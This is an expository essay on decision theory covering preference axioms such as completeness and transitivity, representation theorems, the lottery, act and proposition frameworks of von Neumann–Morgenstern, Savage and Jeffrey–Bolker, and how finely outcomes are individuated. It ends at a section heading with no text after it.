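# Axiomatising an agent's preferences: what they rank, whether they rank everything, and how they change

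## Preference relations and what axioms do

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, values and choices fit together. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything that deliberates and acts. Much of the theory concerns whether the agent considers one option better than another, or at least as good. Axiomatising an agent's preferences means stating general conditions on these comparisons and proving what follows from them. A typical condition is that an agent who ranks x above y, and y above z, also ranks x above z. A typical result is that numbers, which economists call utilities, can describe the whole ranking, with higher numbers for better options.

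Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and held that a person preferred whatever yielded more of it. Later theorists took preference as the starting point and constructed utility from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) dates this reversal to Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way of measuring pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things.

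### Weak preference and what it defines

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y when x is at least as good as y by the agent's own standards. Four cases are possible for any pair: the agent weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, y to x but not x to y, each to the other, or neither to the other.

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Name |
|---|---|---|
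| yes | no | strict preference for x |
| no | yes | strict preference for y |
| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | preferential gap |

An agent who is indifferent between two options has ranked them as equal, while an agent with a preferential gap has not ranked them at all. These are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent favours neither option. A theory that began from strict preference alone could not distinguish the two, which is one good reason to begin from weak preference. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gives the more practical reason that a single condition on weak preference covers strict preference, indifference and mixtures of the two, so each case doesn't have to be written out.

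That condition is transitivity, which requires that if the agent weakly prefers x to y and y to z, then it weakly prefers x to z. Reflexivity requires that every option is at least as good as itself. Completeness requires that there are no preferential gaps, meaning that for any x and y, the agent weakly prefers x to y, or y to x, or both. Completeness implies reflexivity, since x and y may be the same option.

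A preorder is a reflexive and transitive relation. If it also ranks every pair of options, it is a complete preorder, which many authors call a weak order. People often call these relations "partial orders" and "total orders" instead. This is usually harmless but strictly speaking incorrect, because mathematicians require partial and total orders to be antisymmetric, which means that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as x, then x and y are the same thing. Antisymmetry rules out ties between different options. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee therefore has neither a total nor a partial order over drinks, although she may well have a complete preorder.

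### Two careers

The standard example in this field comes from Joseph Raz, who in 1986 imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts it. Call the law career L and the musical career C, and let L+ and C+ be the same careers with similar small raises. The person strictly prefers L+ to L. Here are two answers to where C ranks.

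```
   Complete              With gaps

      L+                    L+
      |                     |         C
    L = C                   L
```

A vertical line joins a better option to a worse one, and the equals sign marks a tie. In the drawing on the right, no line connects C to another option, and its height on the page means nothing.

In the complete version, the person is indifferent between L and C, so by transitivity she prefers L+ to C. A tie with L is one of five positions that C could take: above L+, level with L+, between L+ and L, level with L, or below L. Each gives a different complete preorder. In the version with gaps, C takes none of the five. Raz's own judgement supported this version, since neither career seemed better to him and the higher pay did not seem to make law the better choice, although it should have if the two careers had been level.

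Transitivity still constrains someone whose preferences have gaps. If she does not rank L+ against C, she cannot prefer L to C, because she prefers L+ to L and would then have to prefer L+ to C. The gaps themselves are not transitive. She ranks neither L nor L+ against C, yet she prefers L+ to L. If she were instead indifferent between L and C and between C and L+, transitivity would require her to be indifferent between L and L+.

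### Numbering the options

A representation theorem connects conditions on preferences with a numerical description of them. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a result that relates a decision rule containing theoretical terms, such as "maximise utility", to conditions on presumably observable data. The theorem usually also determines how freely the numbers can be chosen.

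The simplest case has finitely many options and no uncertainty. For this case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that there is a function u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the agent weakly prefers x to y, if and only if the agent's weak preferences are complete and transitive. Hausman illustrates why with Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, putting better ones in higher rows and ties in the same row. Completeness guarantees that every option has a row, and transitivity guarantees that none needs two. She then numbers the rows from the bottom up, which gives the values of u.

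One half of the theorem can be proved by counting. Let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. Suppose the agent weakly prefers x to y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) is at least as great as u(y). Suppose instead that the agent does not weakly prefer x to y. By completeness, it weakly prefers y to x, so by transitivity y is at least as good as everything that x is at least as good as. Since y is also at least as good as itself, and x is not at least as good as y, u(y) is greater than u(x). The other half of the theorem holds because "at least as great as" is complete and transitive among numbers, so any relation that matches it must be too.

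In the complete version of the career example, L+ scores 3 and L and C score 2 each. Scores of 1,000 and 0 would work equally well, as would any others that keep the order. The numbers therefore don't measure how much better one option is than another, and averaging them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory illustrates this with one pair of options that has utilities 2 and 4 and another that has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Since 5 is the highest utility in use, raising it to 10 changes no ranking, but it lifts the second pair's average to 5. Meaningful averages require preferences over gambles and further axioms, which expected utility theory covers. Utility is also not something the agent pursues. Hausman points out that if Jill takes a banana over an apple, the banana's higher number records her preference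 but doesn't explain it.

With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a function can represent a ranking. Hausman's example is Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties. If both features vary continuously, no function represents her ranking, because each level of fuel efficiency would need its own interval of numbers, and the number line cannot contain that many separate intervals. Economists exclude such cases by adding a continuity axiom, which preferences over any finite set of options satisfy automatically.

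The counting method fails on the version with gaps. L+ is at least as good as itself and L, so it scores 2, while L and C score 1 each. These scores imply that the person is indifferent between L and C and prefers L+ to C, and both are false. No other numbering would work, because one of any two numbers is always at least as great as the other, whereas the agent ranks neither option in a gap at least as high as the other. A single function can at most give x a higher number than y whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y. For example, L could have 1, L+ 2, and C any number at all, but someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which differences reflect a preference. Theorists therefore often describe an agent with gaps by a set of utility functions and rely only on the comparisons that hold under every function in the set.

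### What kind of thing a preference is

None of this settles what a preference is, and completeness looks quite different depending on the answer.

Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a comparative judgement that explains a person's choices and is distinct from them. Hausman adds that in economics the judgement is total, meaning that it takes account of everything the agent considers relevant. In ordinary speech, we might say that Bonnie would have preferred to go out with her friends but stayed in because she had promised to babysit. An economist would say that, given her promise, she preferred to stay in. If preferences are judgements, gaps in them are unsurprising. A person may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision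 theory, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgements a person has and does not oblige her to form new ones. But most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring that she be able to fill the gaps without violating the other conditions. The person with two careers can do this in five ways.

Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which depend on what the agent believes. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed, so he eats at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent eats there because he likes it better, so the two behave the same way but have different preferences. Guala's account is also meant to cover agents without human-like minds. A buyer who picks whichever of two cars is ahead on more of three features (comfort, speed and price) can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A hiring committee of three that votes on candidates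 two at a time can produce the same cycle, even if each member's ranking is transitive. On this account both the buyer and the committee have intransitive preferences, although the buyer's cycle comes from a mental short cut and the committee's from a voting rule. Preferences can also have gaps on this account, but a single choice between two options would not reveal one, because an indifferent person also has to take something.

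On another view, a preference is just a pattern in what the agent chooses. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) distinguishes this view from two more modest ideas: a research programme for deriving utility functions from choices, and the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence. If preferences simply are choices, completeness follows almost automatically, because a person offered L or C does something, and whatever she does counts as a ranking. Gaps are then impossible by definition, so completeness is no evidence that she has compared the careers.

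There are also independent reasons for doubt. Beck repeats the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. Inferring that Sam likes wasabi would lead to bad predictions. And if preferring music is just choosing it, then "she chose music because she preferred it" explains nothing. Johanna Thoma has replied to the first problem that we can describe the options as the agent believes them to be. Hausman answers that an observer would then need to know the agent's beliefs just to say what she had chosen. He seems right, and needing to know her beliefs removes most of what made the view attractive.

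### What kind of thing an axiom is

The axioms can also be read in more than one way. Hausman compares two well-known economics textbooks. Completeness and transitivity define rational preferences in the one by Andreu Mas-Colell and co-authors, while in Hal Varian's they are assumptions about the preferences people actually have. Hausman instead treats completeness as a boundary condition, which limits the theory to cases where people can compare their options. He sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank two options.

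Whether transitivity holds can depend on whether it is read as a description, a norm or an approximation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, the first of a thousand cups of coffee has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and calls them equally good, but prefers the first cup to the last. Transitivity is therefore false as a description of this drinker, though it may still hold as a norm if one thinks that a perfectly discerning drinker would not have called neighbouring cups equal. A modeller who wants only a convenient approximation can avoid the problem by measuring sugar in spoonfuls. Another option is to weaken the axioms and accept a different representation, in which the agent strictly prefers x to y only when x's utility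 exceeds y's by more than a fixed threshold.

Gilboa and colleagues ask what a representation theorem adds under these readings. It clearly helps someone giving advice. A person may balk at maximising a function when her deepest concerns are at stake but find completeness and transitivity harmless, and the theorem shows her that accepting these axioms means accepting maximisation. The benefit is harder to see for someone predicting behaviour. If the choices of 78% of a sample are consistent with utility maximisation, the same 78% are consistent with the equivalent axioms, so restating the theory has not made it more accurate. Their answer is that axioms help economists persuade one another, which is useful when a theory is still undeveloped or impossible to test directly, or when every available theory is known to fail somewhere. But the theorem can also lead someone to reject an axiom. A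 person who is sure that no single scale could measure both her careers learns from it that she must give up one of the axioms, and completeness is the natural choice.

### What a modeller has to decide

Before proving anything about the person with two careers, a modeller has to decide what her preferences rank. They might rank the careers themselves. But nobody who enters law school is certain of becoming a successful lawyer, so they might instead rank gambles over careers, or courses of action whose results depend on how the world turns out.

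The options also need a description. Hausman quotes Kenneth Arrow's requirement that it include "everything that matters to the agent", since a preference between coffee and beer, with nothing else specified, changes with the time of day and the weather. But if every difference in context makes a new option, no pattern of choice can violate transitivity, because an option that seems to recur in a cycle is never the same one. So the description has to capture what the agent cares about without being so detailed that the axioms exclude nothing.

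Whether to assume completeness depends on these choices, because it is a mild assumption for investment portfolios but a strong one for ways of life.

No one could observe a complete preference relation over all options. Gilboa and colleagues remark, for example, that no data will show how much petrol households buy when a car costs $10 and a gallon of fuel costs $5,000. Career preferences are even harder to observe because most people choose a career only a few times, so what they say about the alternatives may be the best evidence available.

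Finally, preferences may change over time. Economists normally take them as fixed for the period they study. Hausman regards this as a device for keeping the theory usable, and sees nothing irrational in a change of preference. After ten years of practice, a lawyer may rank L and C quite differently than she did when she was studying. The modeller then has to decide whether her ranking has changed or whether the options, described in full, differ from the ones she ranked as a student.

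## Choosing what is ranked: lotteries, acts or propositions

The person in our example can't be sure that applying to law school or to a conservatoire will lead to a career, so a theory of her preferences has to connect the value she puts on a course of action with its possible outcomes and how likely she thinks they are. Decision theorists have three well-developed ways of doing this, in which the agent ranks lotteries, acts or propositions. The choice among them determines how much she must be able to compare before any theorem applies to her, and whether her probabilities are derived from her preferences or have to be assumed at the start.

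### Lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), had the agent rank lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A certain outcome is a lottery that gives it probability 1. A lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries counts as the single lottery that we get by multiplying the probabilities through. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* lists four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries. The other two, for any lotteries X, Y and Z, come to this:

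- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: she weakly prefers X to Y exactly when she weakly prefers a mixture of X with Z to the same mixture of Y with Z.

To construct a utility scale, we give the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. Continuity implies that for any outcome x there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. There is only one such p, because independence implies that she always prefers a greater chance of the best outcome to a smaller one. We can therefore define u(x) as p.

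Now take any lottery over outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Independence lets us replace each outcome with the mixture of best and worst that she finds equally good, and the result is as good as the original. Only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the chance of the best is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This is the lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers a greater chance of the best outcome, she ranks all lotteries by it.

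Suppose our chooser has filled the gap in her preferences by putting the clarinet career C above both law careers. Her worst outcome is debt and no career, so we set u(C) = 1 and u(debt) = 0. She is indifferent between L for certain and a 70% chance of C with a 30% chance of debt, so u(L) = 0.7. The same procedure gives a job teaching music a utility of 0.4. Law school offers an 80% chance of L and a 20% chance of debt, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56. The conservatoire offers a 30% chance of C, a 50% chance of teaching and a 20% chance of debt, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, and she prefers law school. Someone who ranked the outcomes in the same order and had the same utilities except for u(L) = 0.55 would prefer the conservatoire, because law school would be worth only 0.44 to her.

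So these numbers let us compare differences in utility as well as order the options. We can say, for example, that the step from debt to L is larger than the step from L to C. The end points 0 and 1 are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, and we may multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls this a linear scale.

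All of this depends on completeness. Suppose she did not rank L against C, but preferred both to debt. Then no mixture of C and debt could be exactly as good as L, so the procedure could not give L a number. C for certain could not be as good as L, because she does not rank the two. And if some smaller chance of C were as good as L, then C for certain would be better than L, so she would rank them after all.

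Independence has attracted more criticism than the other axioms. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, with prizes in millions of francs. The first is between 100 for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 500. Many people take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. These preferences violate independence, which requires the agent to ignore what the options share. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, stress that Allais thought these preferences reasonable and meant them as an argument against the axiom, although later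 experimenters mostly treated them as evidence about behaviour. Defenders of the axiom often reply that the outcomes should be described more fully, including the regret of ending up with nothing.

Another limit of the framework matters more for our applicant. Probabilities are part of the lotteries, so somebody must supply them before the framework applies. This works for roulette, where the chances are known, but no one can tell her her chance of succeeding as a lawyer, and reasonable people might disagree about it.

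### Acts

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives probabilities from preferences instead of taking them as given. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, discusses the example Savage used to introduce the objects of his theory. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must either add a sixth egg, which may be rotten, to the omelette or waste it.

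| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, which settle everything relevant outside the cook's control. Each cell is an outcome, which Savage called a consequence, and contains everything the cook cares about. An act is a row. Formally, it is just a function that assigns an outcome to each state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act.

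Savage's ordering axiom requires preferences to be complete and transitive over all acts, where an act is any function from states to outcomes. With two states and six outcomes there are 36 such functions, of which the cook can perform three.

His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them depends only on their outcomes in the other states. Suppose that either of two training courses would leave our chooser teaching in a recession, and that otherwise one leads to L and the other to C. Her preference between the courses must then stay the same if unemployment replaces teaching in both. This allows Savage to speak of what she prefers given that there is no recession. A further axiom, state independence, requires her to rank outcomes in the same order given any event that she thinks possible.

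Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, lays out how probability is derived from preferences between bets. An agent compares two acts. One yields the better of two prizes, by her own ranking, if event A happens and the worse one otherwise. The other yields the better prize if event B happens and the worse one otherwise. If she prefers to bet on A, she regards A as more probable than B. Savage's next axiom requires her to prefer betting on the same event whatever the two prizes are, provided that she prefers one to the other.

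This only shows which events she thinks more probable. To get numerical probabilities, Savage assumes she can divide the states into events as improbable as we like. For example, ten tosses of a coin she considers fair have 1,024 possible sequences. If she would rather bet on A than on a set of 614 of these sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 615 than on A, her probability for A lies between 0.599 and 0.601. More tosses would narrow the range. Savage proves that exactly one probability function fits all her comparisons. Each act then corresponds to a lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method supplies the utilities. The agent ranks acts by P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …, where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s.

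The method fails when an agent's bets do not fit any probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which by Savage's test means they think red more probable. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which means they think black more probable. The bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so these choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Most of Savage's supporters call the choices irrational, while others conclude that rational people need not have precise probabilities. Bradley holds that the choices are rational and consistent with Savage's axioms if the chance of winning counts as part of what the agent cares about.

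### Acts that nobody could perform

One of the cook's 36 functions is a constant act, meaning that it assigns the same outcome, a six-egg omelette, to both states. If the sixth egg is rotten, the cook would have to make a six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a bad one. No world could realise this function, but the ordering axiom requires the cook to rank it. Savage cannot leave it out, because he defines a preference between two outcomes as a preference between the corresponding constant acts.

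Coarser outcomes would help here, since an omelette of some kind is possible with either egg. But state independence requires finer ones. In a 1971 letter, Robert Aumann asked Savage to consider a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and he can bet $100 either on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He bets on her survival, because $100 would be worthless to him without her. Savage's test wrongly implies that he thinks she is more likely to live than the coin is to land heads.

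The outcome could instead be "$100 with his wife alive", but then some acts must yield that outcome in states where she has died. Savage admitted the difficulty was serious. He replied that he could imagine that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband", and he compared such acts to construction lines in geometry, which help with a proof without being part of the figure.

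This defence is unconvincing because, although we can draw a construction line, it is hard to see what a preference about an impossible act would be. In Bradley's example of life insurance, the relevant outcome is being dead with the policy paid out. Savage's theory requires the buyer to have a view about obtaining this outcome in states in which she is alive. Bradley concludes that state independence conflicts with the demand for all functions, because an outcome specific enough to have the same value in every state is usually too specific to occur in every state.

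Karni tries to remove the absurdity by building states out of actions and outcomes. Each state specifies what would result from each available action. With two actions, operating and not operating, and two outcomes, life and death, there are four states. In one of them the wife would die whichever action the couple took. The constant act in which she lives is now an imaginary treatment that would save her even in that state. A person can at least conceive of such a treatment and compare it with other things. Karni also points out that many bets are feasible. Anyone can stake money on a horse race, and only functions such as "this horse wins in every state" are hypothetical.

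Karni acknowledges a drawback of the repair. To isolate the husband's belief about the operation, we would have to ask how he would bet on its success if his wife received the imaginary treatment instead. Nobody could settle that bet, so we would have to rely on what he says he would do. That seems acceptable if preferences are judgements, but it is awkward for those who hope to infer preferences from choices alone.

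Either way, the agent has to rank far more than she will ever choose between. Our chooser might have a firm preference between law school and the conservatoire but no view about a course that leads to a legal career in exactly those states where nobody hires lawyers. This gap violates the completeness requirement in Savage's ordering axiom.

### Propositions

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which the agent instead ranks propositions, such as "I go to law school" or "it rains tomorrow". The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. States, outcomes and acts are all propositions, so the agent has probabilities for her own acts as well as for the weather.

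Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the central formula. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Let A be "I go to law school and succeed", with probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and let B be "I go to law school and fail", with probability 0.3 and desirability 0. Then "I go to law school" has probability 0.5, and its desirability is (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4. This equals the expected utility calculated with the probability of success conditional on going, which is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

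Bolker's axioms include completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, along with two that are special to this theory. One of these, averaging, requires "A or B" to rank strictly between A and B if the agent prefers one to the other, and equally with both if she is indifferent between them. This is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence. In their theory we can mix outcomes in any proportions, while "A or B" always combines A and B in proportion to the probabilities they already have.

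The other axiom, impartiality, concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B both have desirability 10, and C has desirability 0 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" has desirability 5. If B has probability 0.3, "B or C" has desirability 6. So when A and B are equally good, "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good only if A and B are equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whatever third proposition we use, provided that it is not as good as A and B and is incompatible with both. Broome admits that the axiom makes sense only to someone who already accepts expected utility, but adds that the same is true of Savage's axiom about bets.

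In Jeffrey's theory, the agent does not have to rank impossible acts. The other theories use gambles that tie outcomes to events by stipulation, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey's agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, which Jeffrey regarded as the theory's main advantage. She can also judge that insurance makes people careless about their health, or that money is worth less to the sick. Savage's theory requires states to be independent of acts and the value of outcomes to be independent of states, so a modeller would have to redescribe the problem to remove these dependencies.

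Nothing in Jeffrey's theory is a final outcome. Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome. Broome replies that the swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how probable these things are. Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition divides into more specific ones without end, so a proposition's value always depends partly on the agent's beliefs.

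### How loosely preferences fix belief and desire

Savage's theorem determines the agent's probabilities uniquely, but Bolker's usually does not. The law school example shows this if we add that not going has probability 0.5 and desirability −4, which makes the average desirability of everything that might happen zero. The second pair of columns below describes the same preferences as the first.

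| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go and succeed | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 |
| go and fail | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| do not go | 0.5 | −4 | 0.2 | −10 |
| go | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The averaging formula works in both versions, and both put all the propositions in the same order, including combinations such as "go and fail, or do not go", which has desirability −2.5 in one and −4 in the other. But she is more likely to stay away than to go and succeed in the first version, and less likely in the second. Steele and Stefánsson (2025) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that such reversals are unavoidable because, on an infinite domain like Bolker's, any two probability functions that agree on which propositions are more probable are the same function.

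When the average desirability is zero, we may replace P(A) with P(A)(cV(A) + 1) and V(A) with aV(A) / (cV(A) + 1), for any positive a and any c that keeps cV(A) + 1 positive for every A. The table uses a = 1 and c = 0.15, so desirable propositions gain probability and their desirability shrinks to compensate.

Savage avoids this because his theory uses more preferences. He can attach the same prize to one event and then to another, and infer from the change in the agent's attitude how probable she thinks the events are. In Jeffrey's theory, the probability of success at law school is fixed, so we can never observe her attitude to it at a different probability. By leaving out the impossible gambles, Jeffrey therefore also loses the evidence that Savage used to separate belief from desire.

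Uniqueness returns if desirability has no upper or lower limit, since c must then be zero. Savage's theory rules out such preferences because they would allow gambles of infinite value, but Jeffrey's theory contains no such gambles. Another remedy, proposed by James Joyce, is to start from both the agent's preferences and her judgements about which propositions are more probable.

### The dispute over Jeffrey's framework

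Critics have objected to the way Jeffrey's formula treats acts as evidence. Broome illustrates this with twins who think alike. Each may act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. Suppose each has a 90% chance of acting as the other does. The desirability of acting nicely is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But neither twin influences the other, and each does better by being nasty whatever the other does. Most decision theorists conclude that a selfish twin should be nasty, as Savage's theory implies if the other twin's behaviour is the state.

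Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory measures how good it would be for something to be true. A twin would indeed be pleased to learn that she was going to act nicely, but whether she should do so is a separate question. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which defends the Jeffrey–Bolker approach, similarly distinguishes the framework from any rule for choosing. One can keep propositions as the objects of preference and still choose by the causal effects of acts. This seems right, so the twins' case gives no reason to reject propositions as objects.

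According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi raised a more basic objection, that someone freely deciding whether to do something should not assign a probability to doing it. If so, "I go to law school" should not have a probability of 0.5 or any other value, and the formula, which divides by that probability, is undefined. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* takes the opposite view, that a model of an agent's beliefs should include every proposition she can consider, including those about herself.

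Bradley prefers Jeffrey's framework because it places fewer demands on how people describe their decisions. He extends it with conditional propositions so that Savage's acts and formula reappear as a special case. Mongin and Baccelli object that treating states, outcomes and acts as one kind of thing hides the difficulties about how they are related without solving them. They also find Bolker's assumptions too specialised. These assumptions require a structure of endlessly divisible propositions that is essentially unique, and known versions of the theorem for finitely many propositions lack a uniqueness result.

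Averaging also excludes any proposition with probability zero from the ranking. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, but the axiom requires it to lie strictly between A and B. Mongin and Baccelli call this exclusion unpalatable, since theories of games and decisions over time need to cover events that the agent is sure will not happen. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* considers it a virtue, because nobody should have to rank what she considers impossible.

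Their most technical criticism is that the probabilities are not unique. Savage's formula weights outcomes by the probabilities of states, so two descriptions that rank every proposition the same way, like those in the table above, can differ on which of Savage's acts has the higher expected utility. Joyce's remedy would fix this, but Mongin and Baccelli object that it abandons the tradition of deriving belief from preference alone.

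In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) agrees that endlessly divisible propositions and complete preferences fit badly with a theory meant for people of limited abilities, and gives this as one reason for developing a theory that allows gaps. He does not concede the criticism about uniqueness. He had relied mainly on Joyce's theorem, but in 2007 he had also proved one for an enriched version of Jeffrey's theory that starts from preferences alone. That answers the technical criticism, but it adds structure to Jeffrey's original theory, which supports Mongin and Baccelli's claim that the original was not enough. His reply does not address the point about zero probabilities.

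All three frameworks, in their standard forms, require our chooser to rank L and C, but they differ in how much else she must rank.

| Objects | Source of probabilities | What must be comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | part of each lottery's description | all probability distributions over outcomes |
| Acts (Savage) | preferences between bets, which fix them uniquely | all functions from states to outcomes, including acts that nobody could perform |
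| Propositions (Jeffrey and Bolker) | preferences between propositions, which usually leave them partly open | all propositions with a probability above zero, including those about the agent's own acts |

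## Deciding how finely to describe outcomes

A modeller who has chosen between lotteries, acts and propositions still has to describe the outcomes, and the description can determine whether the agent violates an axiom. Arrow requires a description to include everything that matters to the agent, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) does too. Because people often care about what they turned down to get something, meeting this requirement can mean that preferences that seemed to break an axiom satisfy it.

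### Maurice

Broome's standard example is Maurice, who can stay home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and home to Rome because visiting cities bores him. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer home to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone mountaineering. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because that choice seems cultured to him.

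These reasons make some sense, so it is hard to call Maurice irrational. The usual defence is that "home" was actually two outcomes.

| How we describe home | Maurice's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| one outcome | home, Rome, mountaineering, home again |
| two outcomes | home having refused Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home having refused the mountains |

The second ranking has no cycle, but by transitivity it commits Maurice to a new preference for staying at home, having refused Rome, over mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because if he stayed at home when mountaineering was available, his outcome would be staying at home having refused mountaineering. Describing outcomes more finely therefore has a similar drawback to Savage's theory, which required preferences about acts that nobody could perform.

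### The emptiness argument

The same repair works without any appeal to cowardice. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Herb seems simply confused, but his cycle disappears, as Maurice's did, if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes.

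We can do this for any cycle by labelling every option with the alternative offered beside it. Three options make three pairs, which gives six labelled options, each in only one pair. Transitivity only constrains preferences when an option occurs in two comparisons, and none of these does. So if we allow every split, no one's choices could violate the axiom.

Broome used this argument against a view of rationality that he traced to David Hume. His *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational by itself, however strange. Extreme Humeans believe only this, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational and identify these by consistency conditions such as transitivity. If those conditions exclude no pattern of choice, the moderate view is no different from the extreme one.

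### Rational requirements of indifference

Broome's remedy is to restrict the splits by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier and ties it to how good the outcome is. If it really is cowardly to stay at home when the mountains are available, and this makes staying at home worse, then Maurice may split "home". Herb presumably may not split "Fiat", because Fiat shares are no better or worse when Renault is also available.

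Another form of the restriction lets people split outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that differ in no justifier. Herb would then have to rank the two Fiat outcomes equally. But he prefers one of them to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to the other. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer the first Fiat outcome to the second, so his preferences are still inconsistent.

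The two forms are equivalent, because refusing to split an outcome in two means claiming that rationality requires indifference between the two resulting outcomes. Such a requirement makes a single preference irrational regardless of the agent's other preferences, which Humeans say rationality cannot do. Broome concludes that nobody can be a moderate Humean.

It is hard to say which differences are justifiers. Filipović imagines a Maurice who isn't worried about cowardice but knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly because he had refused to climb one. If feeling silly justifies a split, it is unclear why Herb's hatred does not. If feeling silly doesn't justify one, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

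Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that "rational" is also ambiguous here. It may mean only that the extra preference would make the agent's choices coherent, or it may mean that the preference is defensible, which would require asking when courage or politeness is appropriate. They think it better to split an outcome when the agent actually has a preference between the resulting outcomes. A possible reason for someone's choices may not be her reason, so attributing it to her could hide a real violation of the axioms.

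### Humean replies

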